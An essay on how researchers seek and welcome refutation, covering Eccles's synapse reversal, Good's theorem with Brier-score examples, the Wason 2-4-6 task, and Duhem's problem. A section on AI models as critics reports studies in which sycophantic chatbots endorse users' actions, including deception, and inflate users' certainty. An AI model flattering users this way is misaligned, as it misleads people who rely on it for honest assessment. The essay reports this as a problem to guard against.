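# Enjoying Being Wrong: How Researchers Learn to Seek and Welcome Refutation, and Whether It Makes Them More Accurate

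## What it means to welcome refutation, and why it should pay

Welcoming refutation means looking for evidence against one's own beliefs and being glad to find it. Philosophers have praised this attitude since antiquity, and many scientists say they share it. Some forecasters now try to train themselves in it, as do some researchers in AI alignment, who work on making AI systems act as people intend. Advocates tend to treat three claims as one: that correction is useful, that people can learn to enjoy it, and that those who enjoy it are more often right. Each claim needs its own evidence, since a person can accept the first and doubt the other two.

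### Eccles and the electrical synapse

The stock example from the laboratory is John Eccles (1903–1997), an Australian neurophysiologist and Nobel laureate. For almost two decades he defended a theory of how nerve cells communicate at the synapse, the junction where one cell acts on another, and in 1951 he refuted it himself. Eccles held that the electrical current of an arriving impulse excited the next cell directly, and that any chemical effect was slow and secondary. His opponents, led by the pharmacologists Henry Dale and Otto Loewi, held that the nerve ending released a chemical that carried the signal. Physiologists called the dispute the war of the soups and the sparks.

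By 1942, the evidence had begun to turn against the sparks. That year, after experiments with drugs, Eccles accepted "with some misgiving" that a chemical, acetylcholine, carried the signal from nerve to muscle, he recalled in *My Life-long Search for the “Self” in Ourselves* (2025), a memoir he gave to his daughter in 1991. He was still depressed over his failed predictions when he met the philosopher Karl Popper, according to the neuroscientist Gordon Shepherd's biographical entry *Eccles, John Carew*.

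Popper was then teaching in Christchurch, New Zealand, and in May 1945 he gave five lectures at Eccles's university in Dunedin. He taught that scientists guess at an answer, state the guess precisely enough that an experiment could contradict it, and then try to contradict it, rather than building theories by piling up favourable observations. He reasoned that observations can refute a general claim but cannot prove it. In a comment on one of Eccles's later lectures, David Siegel gave the example that no number of white swans can establish that all swans are white, but a single black one contradicts the claim.

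Popper also changed how Eccles felt about falsified hypotheses, which he had thought were a sign of failure. In an essay for a volume edited by Mario Bunge, which a website reprints in part as *Sir John Eccles on falsification*, Eccles wrote that he learned from Popper that falsification was no disgrace, and that a scientist whose hypothesis is falsified "should even rejoice", because the rejection clears the way for new ideas.

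Popper's advice at first made Eccles bolder in defending an error. Popper criticised a draft in two long letters, and in December 1945 Eccles published a detailed electrical model of the synapse in *Nature*, with a list of predictions to test. He applied the model even to the junction of nerve and muscle, where he had conceded three years earlier that transmission was chemical. He later called this a serious defect of the paper, and by 1949 he defended the model only for the spinal cord. Part of his evidence there was that acetylcholine had little effect on a frog's spinal cord. *Circuits and Synapses*, a later opinion piece on the history, points out that he took this result for one chemical as evidence against transmission by any chemical.

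Some nerve impulses quieten the next cell, which was hard to explain with an electrical theory in which current simply passes along. In 1947 Eccles and his colleague C. McC. Brooks proposed that a small intermediate cell, the Golgi cell, set up currents that damped its neighbour. In early tests, Brooks and Eccles recorded from outside the cells and found close agreement with what the electrical hypothesis predicted (Bechtel, 2023, *Minding the gap*).

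Testing whether inhibition was electrical or chemical required an electrode inside a cell. In 1951 Eccles, Jack Coombs and Lawrence Brock pushed glass pipettes, with tips half a thousandth of a millimetre wide, into single motor neurons in a cat's spinal cord. The trace on the screen should go up if inhibition was electrical and down if it was chemical. On the night of 20 August it went down, to what Eccles remembered as "my amazement and initial chagrin". He added that he "had in the end to rejoice" in the fall of a theory he called his dream child. He then also gave up the idea that excitation in the spinal cord was electrical, since the excitatory responses matched the inhibitory ones in everything except direction. Dale likened him to Saul on the road to Damascus, a remark quoted in Curtis and Andersen's memoir for the Australian Academy of Science, *John Carew Eccles 1903-1997*.

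Scholars disagree about how much credit Popper deserves for this. Curtis and Andersen trace the precise statement of the electrical hypothesis mainly to the 1945 meeting. *Soups and Sparks Revisited* (Borck, 2017), which draws on archival sources, finds that Popper hardly changed what Eccles did at the bench. Borck attributes the change of view to moves between laboratories, new instruments and new colleagues, and credits Popper with giving Eccles a critical distance that helped him present his evidence persuasively. Bechtel finds the switch abrupt for someone so invested in the dispute, and offers two more reasons for it. Eccles's own work around 1940 had already shown him the strengths of the chemical account, and the new electrodes gave him a research programme that would flourish whichever side was right. These explanations can all be partly true, and together they make the case weak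 evidence that Eccles's attitude to refutation changed his mind, since he had other reasons to give up the electrical hypothesis and described his joy only afterwards.

He was also selective about who refuted him. According to Shepherd, Eccles added to Popper's doctrine the corollary that only Eccles could disprove Eccles's hypotheses. Shepherd gives no source for the remark, but his account of the 1950s fits it. When Eccles's former student Wilfrid Rall used Eccles's own recordings to argue that a nerve cell combines its inputs mostly in its branches, Eccles fought the idea for years and, in Shepherd's judgement, greatly delayed its recognition. Eccles was also reluctant to share the refutation of 1951. Fearing that a rival laboratory in Seattle would hear of it, he had the inhibitory records printed upside down so that they would look like ordinary excitation.

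### Being wrong and finding out

"Enjoying being wrong" can mean enjoying an error or enjoying its discovery, and only the second is sensible advice. Eccles was wrong about inhibition on 19 August 1951 and felt fine. He felt chagrin on the 20th, when he found out. Researchers have reason to welcome that discovery because an unnoticed error leads to misdirected experiments and bad decisions, and the damage can stop once they notice it.

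Socrates relies on this distinction in Plato's *Gorgias* (458a). He tells the orator Gorgias that he is as glad to be refuted as he is to refute anyone who says something untrue. If anything, he considers being refuted the greater benefit, because it is better to be rid of a great evil oneself than to rid someone else of it, and he thinks few evils are as great as a false belief about the matters they are discussing. He then offers to end the conversation if Gorgias does not share this attitude.

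Seeking refutation also differs from welcoming it. Researchers seek refutation before the evidence arrives, by stating an idea precisely and choosing the test most likely to prove it wrong. Welcoming refutation means reacting well to the result. An anxious researcher may look for flaws in her own work because she dreads a rival finding them first, and hate every one she finds. An easy-going colleague may accept correction cheerfully but never look for it. Eccles sought refutation in his own laboratory and, after a moment's dismay, took it well, but he often resisted it when it came from other people.

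A person can welcome a correction without enjoying it. In his Scientific American article *The Curious Joy of Being Wrong*, a psychologist describes revising his religious beliefs after his brother's death. He is glad he did it but says the process "sure wasn't pleasant".

### What a free test is worth

Socrates and Popper mostly spoke of beliefs as true or false, but the modern argument for welcoming refutation uses degrees of belief. A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim, from 0% to 100%. An update is a change of credence in response to evidence or argument, and a refutation is evidence or argument that should greatly lower a credence.

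A refutation rarely settles a question for good. The 1951 recordings were strong evidence against the Golgi-cell theory of one inhibitory pathway, and for a few years physiologists took chemical transmission to be the general rule. Then other researchers, using the same recording technique, found synapses that work electrically. *Kuhnian revolutions in neuroscience* notes that they even found electrical inhibition, which Eccles had abandoned as an explanation, though in other cells.

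Calibration and the Brier score are two measures of how good a set of credences is. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of the claims to which a well-calibrated person gives 80%, about 80% turn out true. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, measures the error of a forecast. On a yes-or-no question it is twice the square of the gap between the credence and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. It runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (certain and wrong), and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.5. A person expects to get her best score by honestly reporting the credence she holds.

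Suppose a researcher gives an idea a credence of 80%. She will score 2 × 0.2², or 0.08, if the idea is right and 2 × 0.8², or 1.28, if it is wrong. Weighted by her own credence, her expected score is 0.32.

Now suppose she can run a test that passes 90% of right ideas and 20% of wrong ones. Out of a hundred ideas like hers, eighty are right, and 72 of those pass and 8 fail. Of the twenty wrong ones, 4 pass and 16 fail. So 76 ideas pass, 72 of them right, and a pass should raise her credence to 72/76, or about 95%. The other 24 fail, 8 of them right, and a failure should lower it to 8/24, or about 33%.

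| Result | Ideas out of 100 | Of which right | Credence after | Expected Brier score if she updates | Expected Brier score if she stays at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 76 | 72 | 95% | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Failure | 24 | 8 | 33% | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Average | 100 | 80 | 80% | 0.18 | 0.32 |

Averaged over both results, her credence after the test is 80%, exactly what it was before. This holds for any test, because if she expected the result to raise her credence on balance, she would already have a reason to raise it now. A likely small rise must therefore be balanced by an unlikely large fall. Here she has a 76% chance of gaining about 15 points and a 24% chance of losing about 47. *Update Yourself Incrementally*, an essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky on Read the Sequences, concludes that it is silly to investigate a question and be terrified of revising downward. He suggests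 celebrating with champagne or pizza on realising that a cherished belief has gone. The arithmetic shows that a person who can only imagine her credence rising has made a mistake, though it doesn't by itself make a fall enjoyable.

Her average credence stays the same, but her expected score improves from 0.32 to about 0.18 because the test has sorted her ideas into a group that is mostly right and a group that is mostly wrong. She was well calibrated at 80% and still is at 95% and 33%, so the gain does not come from better calibration.

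Failures come less than a quarter of the time but supply about three quarters of the benefit. A pass leaves her believing roughly what she already thought and improves her expected score by 0.04. A failure improves it by 0.44, from 0.88 to 0.44. A failure may not feel like an improvement, because it leaves her less sure of herself than before, and her expected score of 0.44 looks worse than the 0.32 she started with. But the 0.32 assumed that the idea was 80% likely to be true, and the failure has made it much less likely. The fair comparison is with the 0.88 she would score on average if she still believed the idea at 80%.

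In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved the general result in a three-page note, *On the Principle of Total Evidence*. He was answering a puzzle posed by the philosopher A. J. Ayer. A bettor can work out a horse's chance of winning from the jockey alone, or from the jockey and everything else she knows. Ayer asked why she should prefer the probability based on more evidence, since each is correct relative to its own evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes Good's reply and its forerunners. Frank Ramsey had proved something similar in a note that lay unpublished in Cambridge, the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931, and L. J. Savage published a proof in 1954.

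Good considered a person who must choose one of several acts and may first see the result of a free experiment. Let f(j, k) stand for what act j contributes to her expected benefit through the cases in which the result is k. If she chooses now, she must pick a single act for all the results, and the best she can do is the largest total over k. If she waits, she can pick the best act for each result separately. So

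Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k).

The left side, where she waits, can never be smaller, because she can still pick the same act whatever the result. The two sides are equal only if one act is best in every case. In forecasting, the act is the probability she reports and the benefit is a low Brier score. Any result that moves her credence also changes the best report. A free test that might move her credence therefore improves her expected score, and a test that could not move it leaves that score unchanged.

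### What the argument takes for granted

Good's theorem concerns what a person should expect given her own beliefs, and she can still be unlucky. In the example, 8 of the hundred ideas are right but fail the test, and 4 are wrong but pass. In those 12 cases she scores worse than if she had not run the test. Mistaken refutations like the 8 are common enough in practice that researchers need to guard against them.

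She must also update correctly, which takes accurate figures for the test as well as willingness. Suppose the test was worthless and passed 76% of ideas whether they were right or wrong, but she believed it passed 90% of right ideas and 20% of wrong ones. Her expected score would worsen from 0.32 without the test to about 0.46. Even with a good test, a researcher who moves to 95% on a pass but explains away every failure and stays at 80% has an expected score of about 0.29, losing about three quarters of the improvement the test could have given.

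The evidence must also be free, in the sense that getting it has no drawbacks of any kind. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, the philosopher Schwarz calls Good's conclusion plainly false as a general claim and looks for the problem in the proof's assumptions. Looking can spoil the thing observed, as when a cook opens the oven to see whether the soufflé has risen. Learning can itself be unwelcome, as when someone halfway through a detective novel finds out the ending. Tests also take time and money.

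Good's proof also leaves out the pain of learning that one was wrong. Most people feel it at least a little, and it can affect how well they learn. If a person minds failing a test more than she values an improvement of 0.14 in her expected score, she can turn the test down without contradicting the theorem. If she learned to enjoy correction, she might take more tests. Her enjoyment would not change the 95% or the 33%, and she would still have to move her confidence to whichever figure the result supported.

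## How to look for evidence against one's own ideas, and how far to trust it

The researcher with the 80% idea already had a good test, but researchers usually have to think of one. People tend to think of tests that their idea would pass even if it were wrong. Psychologists have studied this tendency since 1960 with a puzzle about three numbers.

### The 2-4-6 task

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, gave the puzzle to 29 psychology undergraduates, one at a time. He told each student that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule he had in mind. To find the rule, the student wrote down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for choosing each, and Wason said after each set whether it fitted. He asked students to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident of it. If the rule was wrong, he told them so, and they continued until they found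 the right one, gave up or had spent 45 minutes.

The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Students usually thought of something narrower, most often numbers that go up in twos. A student with that idea might try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, hear both times that her numbers fit, and announce her rule with confidence. But numbers that go up in twos always increase, so tests like these could never show her that she was wrong. She needed to try a set that her rule forbids, such as 2, 4, 7, and hear that it fits. A forbidden set such as 6, 4, 2 would not help, because Wason would tell her that it did not fit, as her rule predicted.

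Only six of the 29 students got the rule right at their first announcement. Those six had tried eight sets of numbers on average, and more of the sets conflicted with the ideas they had written down than fitted them. The 22 students whose first announcement was wrong had tried fewer than four sets on average, and about four sets fitted their ideas for every one that conflicted with them.

Being told they were wrong helped the students less than one might expect. After a wrong announcement, 16 of the next 31 sets of numbers still fitted the rule that Wason, who knew the answer, had just rejected. Three students announced the same rule again in different words. One of them first said that "the middle number is the arithmetic mean of the other two", then that neighbouring numbers differ by the same amount.

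Wason's students had little reason to be attached to a rule about three numbers. *Positive Bias*, a forum essay on the task, calls their mistake "cold" for this reason and argues that it happens below the level of deliberate thought, so people can hear lectures about it for days and still make it. If that is right, learning to enjoy refutation would not have helped most of the students, because they rarely ran a test that could prove them wrong.

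### When an expected "yes" can expose an error

Wason took his results as evidence that people seek confirmation when they should seek refutation. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, thought this was too harsh. They described what the students did as positive testing, which means testing cases one expects to have the property in question, while a negative test examines a case one expects to lack it. The kind of test that can expose an error depends on how the guess relates to the truth, as the table shows for a student who guesses that the numbers go up in twos.

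| True rule | Positive test (she expects a "yes") | Negative test (she expects a "no") |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | Always gets a "yes", so it cannot expose the error | 2, 4, 7 gets a "yes" and exposes it |
| Three even numbers | 1, 3, 5 gets a "no" and exposes it | 4, 6, 2 gets a "yes" and exposes it |
| Consecutive even numbers | 1, 3, 5 gets a "no" and exposes it | Always gets a "no", so it cannot expose the error |

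Wason deliberately created the situation in the top row, where the guess is too narrow. When the guess is too broad, as in the bottom row, negative tests can't reveal the error. Klayman and Ha give the example of a manufacturer that believes television commercials are the way to sell its products, when only prime-time commercials work. If it tries magazines and billboards, they will fail, as it predicted. It will discover its mistake only by running more television commercials and noticing that the daytime ones don't work.

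Researchers do not know in advance which situation they are in, so Klayman and Ha worked out which kind of test is more likely to produce a refutation. Let t be the proportion of all cases that have the property, and h the proportion that the guess picks out. Let z⁺ be the chance that a positive test refutes the guess, and z⁻ the chance that a negative test does. The cases that have the property are those the guess picks out correctly plus those it misses, so

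t = h(1 − z⁺) + (1 − h)z⁻.

If the guess is about the right size, so that h equals t, this becomes

z⁺ = z⁻ × (1 − t)/t.

Positive tests are therefore more likely to refute the guess whenever fewer than half of all cases have the property, and for rare properties the difference is large. Suppose ten people in a thousand have a disease, and a theory identifies ten people as ill, six of them correctly. A doctor who examines one of the ten people identified as ill has a 40% chance of finding an error. If she examines one of the other 990, her chance is 4 in 990, or about 0.4%.

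Klayman and Ha argue that real investigations mostly concern things that are rare in this sense, such as schizophrenia or tornadoes, and that positive testing is a sensible habit in such cases. It failed Wason's students because their guess was much narrower than the true rule. About one in six sets of three numbers fits the rule, which was increasing order, but far fewer go up in twos.

Where to look also depends on which error would do more harm. A manager who mainly fears hiring incompetent people should check on the applicants she judged competent. Someone screening for a dangerous infection should worry more about the people who tested negative, since a missed case can spread the disease.

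The advice to "seek disconfirmation" can mean testing cases that should come out negative if one's idea is right, or testing the cases most likely to prove the idea wrong. Klayman and Ha complain that psychologists had confused the two. Popper recommended the second. In Wason's puzzle they happen to coincide, which is one reason to be careful about applying its lesson elsewhere.

### Telling people to disconfirm

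In 1980, Ryan Tweney and his colleagues told people doing the 2-4-6 task to try to refute their guesses. People readily adopted the strategy but did not discover the rule any more efficiently. Introducing the idea of disconfirmation only after people had a strongly held guess made no difference either. Teaching them to consider several hypotheses at once made their performance worse.

Changing the puzzle helped a great deal. Tweney's group told people that every set of three numbers was either a "DAX" or a "MED", and asked them to find the rule for each. The DAX rule was Wason's increasing order, and everything else was a MED. According to Klayman and Ha, people in this version ran even fewer negative tests than usual. They treated DAX and MED as separate ideas and tested each with examples they expected to fit. But a set someone expected to be a MED was also one she expected not to be a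 DAX, so she was testing the limits of the DAX rule without having to think of it as trying to refute herself.

The plain instruction worked better in other experiments. In *How disconfirmatory, confirmatory and combined strategies affect group problem solving* (1984), groups tried to work out the rule behind a card game. Groups told to disconfirm played cards they thought would be wrong, and they solved 72% of the problems. Groups told to play cards they thought would be right solved 25%, and groups that combined the strategies solved 50%. The experimenters then gave individuals the 2-4-6 task, and those trained to disconfirm again did better.

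Gorman and Gorman (1984), in *A Comparison of Disconfirmatory, Confirmatory and Control Strategies on Wason's 2-4-6 Task*, also found that people told to disconfirm solved the puzzle significantly more often. They attributed the difference between this result and the failures in earlier studies to feedback. In their version, nobody learned whether a guess was right until the experiment was over. In Wason's version, people can announce a guess and let the experimenter refute it, so they have less need to try to refute it themselves. Scientists usually have nobody who can tell them whether a guess is right, so the Gormans' version is closer to research.

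But the advantage disappeared when the rule got broader. In *Disconfirmation and Dual Hypotheses*, participants had to discover that the three numbers must all be different. Those told to disconfirm proposed more sets that went against their guesses, but they could not get the information they needed and did not do significantly better than the others. With this rule, almost any set a person tries gets a "yes", since about 97% of random draws of three numbers from 1 to 100 have no repeats. She has to think of repeating a number before she can get a "no".

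More recent experiments give people a hint about where to look. Branchini, Bianchi and Burro (2025), in *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task*, note that over the decades only about 20% of people have solved the task at their first attempt. They asked some participants to list the properties of 2, 4, 6, name the opposite of each, and use the opposites to make new sets. Someone who lists "going up" will then think of "going down" and try a descending set. The instructions nearly doubled the success rate. These participants tested no more sets than the others, but they repeated a guess less often and were more likely to notice that order mattered.

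A good example can have the same effect. In experiments by Maggie Gale and Linden Ball, which Branchini and colleagues review, people looked for the DAX and MED rules after seeing one example of each. About 75% succeeded when the MED example was 6, 4, 2, which differs from 2, 4, 6 only in order, the feature the rule depends on. About 20% succeeded when it was 4, 4, 4.

Branchini and colleagues describe the evidence on whether it helps to simply tell people to disconfirm their ideas as controversial, which seems fair. The instruction gives people a goal, but the experiments suggest that they also need a specific alternative in mind. People who have one can find the right rule without trying to refute anything.

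### Considering the opposite

The same contrast between a goal and a specific alternative appears when people judge evidence others have gathered. In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave students who supported or opposed the death penalty the same two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and the other that it does not. Each side thought the study that agreed with it was better done, and reading both left the two sides further apart in their views.

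Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the Opposite*, repeated the experiment with added instructions. They asked some students to be as objective and unbiased as possible, and others to consider, at each step, whether they would have rated a study the same way if exactly the same method had produced the opposite result. Students told to be unbiased were as biased as those who got no added instructions. Students who considered the opposite rated the two studies more evenly, and their opinions did not move apart in the same way.

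A second experiment concerned judgements of personality. People who want to find out whether someone is an extravert tend to ask questions that assume it, such as what the person does to liven up a party. Asking people to consider the opposite again reduced this bias more than asking them to be fair did.

One likely reason is that people who are told to be fair believe they already are. The question about the opposite result gives them something to check. For example, a student who dismissed a study because it compared only neighbouring states has to ask whether she would have objected to that comparison if the result had supported her view.

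The experiments measured bias, so the researchers could not say which students ended up closer to the truth about deterrence. It is also reasonable to be somewhat more suspicious of a surprising study than of an expected one. If a person is 95% confident in a claim, with good reason, a study that contradicts her is more likely to contain a mistake than one that agrees with her. The question is still useful because it makes her notice how much of her criticism concerns the method and how much comes from her prior belief.

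### Writing so that critics can find the mistake

A researcher can also write in a way that helps other people find her errors. In the podcast episode *Taking pleasure in being wrong* (Clearer Thinking, 2022), Buck Shlegeris, then chief technology officer of the AI alignment research organisation Redwood Research, says that when he writes he often aims to be "falsified easily", even if that makes his claims harder to defend. He might admit at the top of a document that he could be wrong about much of it, then state each claim as bluntly as he can and stress where he disagrees with what people normally think, so that readers can point out mistakes.

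His example is an opinion he had formed that week. He used to think machine learning was mostly a matter of good intuitions, but had come to think the hard part was the engineering needed to run experiments. He exaggerated this view and, for a while, interpreted everything he heard through it, to see how often he had to make exceptions. He expects such a theory to be wrong in places, and wants to find out where before he adds any qualifications.

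The host, Spencer Greenberg, contrasts this with writers who say that something happens, add that sometimes it doesn't, and conclude that we should take it into account anyway. Nobody can refute such a passage because it hardly claims anything. This hedging protects writers from embarrassment, but also from correction. For example, few people will object to "Engineering may sometimes matter more than intuition", so the writer will learn nothing from the lack of objections.

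Blunt writing overstates the writer's confidence. Someone who is 60% sure but writes as though he were 95% sure can mislead readers who skipped the warning at the top. Giving a number avoids this. "I put 60% on this claim, and here is what would change my mind" is both honest and easy to attack. Vague hedges are worth avoiding because they hide what the writer thinks.

Blunt claims also need critics who can answer them. Shlegeris describes a recent conversation in which he led himself and someone very smart but slower to respond to false conclusions by making bad arguments quickly. He warns that a clever teenager who wins every argument at school may end up with silly opinions, because making more sense than the people around you is a low standard. To practise against people who could easily beat him, he spent part of a year studying organic chemistry as an amateur and putting his ideas to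 people who knew the subject far better. He found this satisfying, but says that finding out whether one is right can be deeply unpleasant. The case for writing bluntly rests on his own experience, and he does not claim that it has been tested.

### AI models as critics

A researcher who cannot find a patient expert can now ask an AI model to look for mistakes. Models' ability to do this has changed quickly. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested models on 83 published papers containing 91 errors serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of the errors. Only 6% of the problems it reported were among these errors, although some of the others may have been real mistakes that nobody had recorded.

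Later that year Federico Bianchi and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, built a checker on the newer model GPT-5 and ran it on published AI papers. They limited it to mistakes that can be settled definitely, such as a wrong formula or calculation. Human experts examined 316 of the mistakes it reported and confirmed 263 (83%). An author using such a checker should expect about one in six of its criticisms to be wrong, so she has to check each one before acting on it. A clean result also doesn't prove that the paper is sound, because the 83% doesn't measure how many mistakes the checker missed.

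By 2026 AI models were also refuting conjectures that mathematicians had failed to settle for decades. In July the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which he had found with Anthropic's model Fable 5. The conjecture, posed by Ott-Heinrich Keller in 1939, is roughly that a certain kind of map built from polynomials can always be reversed. The counterexample, which was 216 characters long according to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*, is a map that satisfies the conditions but sends several points to the same place, so it can't be reversed. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* points out that its brevity made it easy for other mathematicians to check. They could do so without trusting the model or even knowing that one was involved.

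People often neglected such searches when only humans could do them, since few want to spend years looking for a counterexample to something they believe. The Hirsch conjecture, for example, put a limit on the number of edges one must walk along to get between any two corners of a many-dimensional solid. According to *guessing the truth* (2010), a blog post about such guesses, people believed it for a very long time, and most work went into proving better limits. Then Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010. Mathematicians moved on to a weaker version, the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, and in November 2026 OpenAI published a disproof of that too.

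Gil Kalai, who led an open online project on the polynomial Hirsch conjecture in 2010, wrote in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (2026) that he was "especially happy" to see it refuted. But the project had set out to prove or disprove the conjecture, and Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, says that experts were split and most would not have bet either way. So Kalai was pleased to have an answer, which is easier than enjoying being wrong.

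David Harvey's reaction a month earlier is more informative, because he had reason to expect the opposite. In 2021 he and Joris van der Hoeven published a method for multiplying two numbers of n binary digits in about n log n steps. Mathematicians widely believed that no method could do better. In October 2026 OpenAI published a faster one that builds on theirs. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, calls the new bound "utterly ridiculous" and remarks that most of the company's other results "were at least supposed to be true". He also writes of the pain and the "profound sense of loss" in his professional community.

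Harvey still took the result seriously. He tried to read the papers but soon gave up, then spent two weeks questioning another AI model, Claude Fable 5.1, about the main one. He did not understand the explanations at first, so he kept asking until he could follow parts of the argument. He concluded that the result was plausible, but stressed how much he had not checked and said that a computer-checked proof would greatly increase his confidence. Although his note congratulates the company and its model, it is a good example of someone changing his mind through persistent questioning, without much joy.

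Relying on an AI model to explain things is also risky because models tend to agree with the people they talk to. Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did, even when the users described deceiving someone. In one of two experiments, which involved 1,604 people in total, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. Those who got a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more.

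*Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (Rathje and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for political opinions, from three experiments with 3,285 people. A short conversation with an agreeable chatbot made people more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. People preferred the agreeable chatbot and thought it unbiased. The researchers measured certainty rather than accuracy, so people who became less sure of an opinion may have moved away from the truth. But asking a flattering model whether one has made a mistake is a poor test, because the model will approve either way.

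Lord, Lepper and Preston's question suggests a way to check for this. A researcher can show a model the same argument in two separate conversations, once as her own and once as the work of a rival she doubts. If the verdicts differ, they depend partly on whose argument the model was told it was. She can also ask for things she can verify without trusting the model, such as a counterexample or the line where a proof fails.

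### Giving up too soon

People who learn to look for refutations may also come to believe them too easily. The test in the 80% example was a good one, but it still failed 10% of right ideas. A single failure therefore lowered the researcher's credence from 80% to 33%, which is too high to treat the idea as refuted.

Of a thousand such ideas, 800 are right. On the first test, 80 of the right ones and 160 of the wrong ones fail. She gives those 240 a second, independent test, so a right idea again has only a 10% chance of failing. This time 8 right ideas and 128 wrong ones fail. Only about 6% of these 136 are right, and she can reasonably drop them. The second test is passed by 72 right ideas and 32 wrong ones, and her credence in those should recover to 69%.

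If she drops every idea after one failure, she throws away 80 good ideas. Waiting for a second failure reduces that to 8, but she has to run 240 more tests and keeps 32 wrong ideas a little longer. Which is better depends on how much time and money a test takes and how valuable a good idea is.

Her forecasts also suffer if she overreacts. If she gave up on the idea after one failure and moved to 0%, her expected Brier score would be 0.67. That is better than the 0.88 she would get by staying at 80%, but the improvement is only about half what she would get by moving to 33%. Someone who has learned to take pride in saying "I was wrong" could easily make this mistake, since a dramatic reversal is more satisfying to announce than a move to 33%.

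This assumes that the second test is independent of the first. If a right idea failed because a thermometer was broken, it will fail again with the same thermometer. In the extreme case, the same equipment always gives the same result, so all 240 ideas fail again, 80 of them are still right, and her credence should stay at 33% however often she repeats the test. A second failure counts for much more if another person gets it with different equipment.

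### Blaming the apparatus

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) that a scientist never tests an idea alone. To get a prediction from it, she also has to assume that her instruments work, that her samples are pure and that she understands the conditions. If the prediction fails, the idea or at least one of these assumptions is false, but she cannot tell which by logic alone. Philosophers call this the Duhem problem.

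She still can't blame whatever she likes, because she can use probability to divide the blame. Suppose that the equipment is faulty in 10% of tests, that faulty equipment always reports a failure, and that a right idea always passes when the equipment works. Of a thousand tests, 100 use faulty equipment and fail, 80 of them on right ideas and 20 on wrong ones. Another 140 fail because the idea is wrong and the working equipment detects it, which makes 240 failures, as before. The equipment was faulty in 100 of those 240, so a failure should raise her credence that the equipment is faulty from 10% to 42% and lower her credence in the idea from 80% to 33%.

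She should therefore inspect the equipment first. If it is sound, only the 140 wrong ideas remain and she can drop hers. If it is faulty, 80 of the 100 remaining ideas are right, so her confidence returns to 80%, where it was before the test. Real inspections are rarely so conclusive, but they can still change her confidence a lot in either direction.

The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier twice defended Newton's theory of gravity by proposing unseen matter, and he was right only the first time. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from the path the theory predicted. He attributed this to an unknown planet and calculated where it should be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune close to that place. Later he found that Mercury was straying too, and proposed unseen matter near the Sun. Astronomers searched for decades for a planet they named Vulcan, but it was not there. Newton's theory was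 at fault, and Einstein's general relativity explained Mercury's orbit in 1915. Le Verrier had no reason in advance to think his second explanation was worse than his first. Both were more than excuses, because each made a prediction that astronomers could check.

The danger is that people check the equipment only when they dislike the result. In Duhem's terms, a test that passes also rests on assumptions that may be false. A researcher who repairs her apparatus after every failure but never looks at it after a success will gradually accumulate errors that favour her ideas. She can guard against this by deciding before the test what she will inspect, and inspecting it whatever the result. If she has not done so, she can ask the question from the death-penalty experiment: would she have doubted the thermometer if its reading had supported her idea?

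### When a whole field gives up

Dropping a good idea too soon does more harm when a whole field does it than when one person does, because nobody is left to discover the mistake. In 1954 the American doctor Eddy Palmer examined samples from more than a thousand stomachs and reported no sign of bacteria living there. Researchers mostly abandoned the idea that bacteria cause ulcers and concentrated on stomach acid. But Palmer had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. In the 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren found the bacterium and showed its connection with ulcers, for which they received the Nobel Prize in 2005.

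The philosopher Kevin Zollman modeled such cases mathematically in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010). In his model, a group of scientists chooses between two treatments, one of which is better. Each scientist starts with her own opinion of how well each treatment works. In every round, she gives a batch of patients the treatment she thinks is better, then sees her own results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with. She updates correctly on all these results and chooses again.

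The group can still settle on the worse treatment. If the better one has an unlucky run early on and everyone hears about it at once, everyone may switch to the worse one. From then on nobody collects evidence about the better treatment, so the mistake can last forever. This can happen even though each scientist handles the evidence properly, because she also uses her current opinion to decide which evidence to collect next.

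Zollman found that groups whose members share fewer results take longer to agree but are more often right in the end. When the better treatment happens to get bad results, word spreads slowly, so somebody is still trying it and may get results that correct the false impression. Strong initial opinions can have the same benefit, because some scientists will keep using the better treatment after a few bad results, even when everyone shares everything. But if a group combines strong opinions with little sharing, its members may keep disagreeing and never settle on the right answer. Zollman concluded that a field needs disagreement that lasts for a while and then ends.

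For *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran the simulations with a wider range of settings. Sharing less helped only when the problem was hard, with few scientists, small batches of patients and treatments that were nearly equally good. In other settings, well-connected groups did about as well and reached agreement faster. The researchers doubted that such models could show how much real scientists should share without better evidence about which settings match real research.

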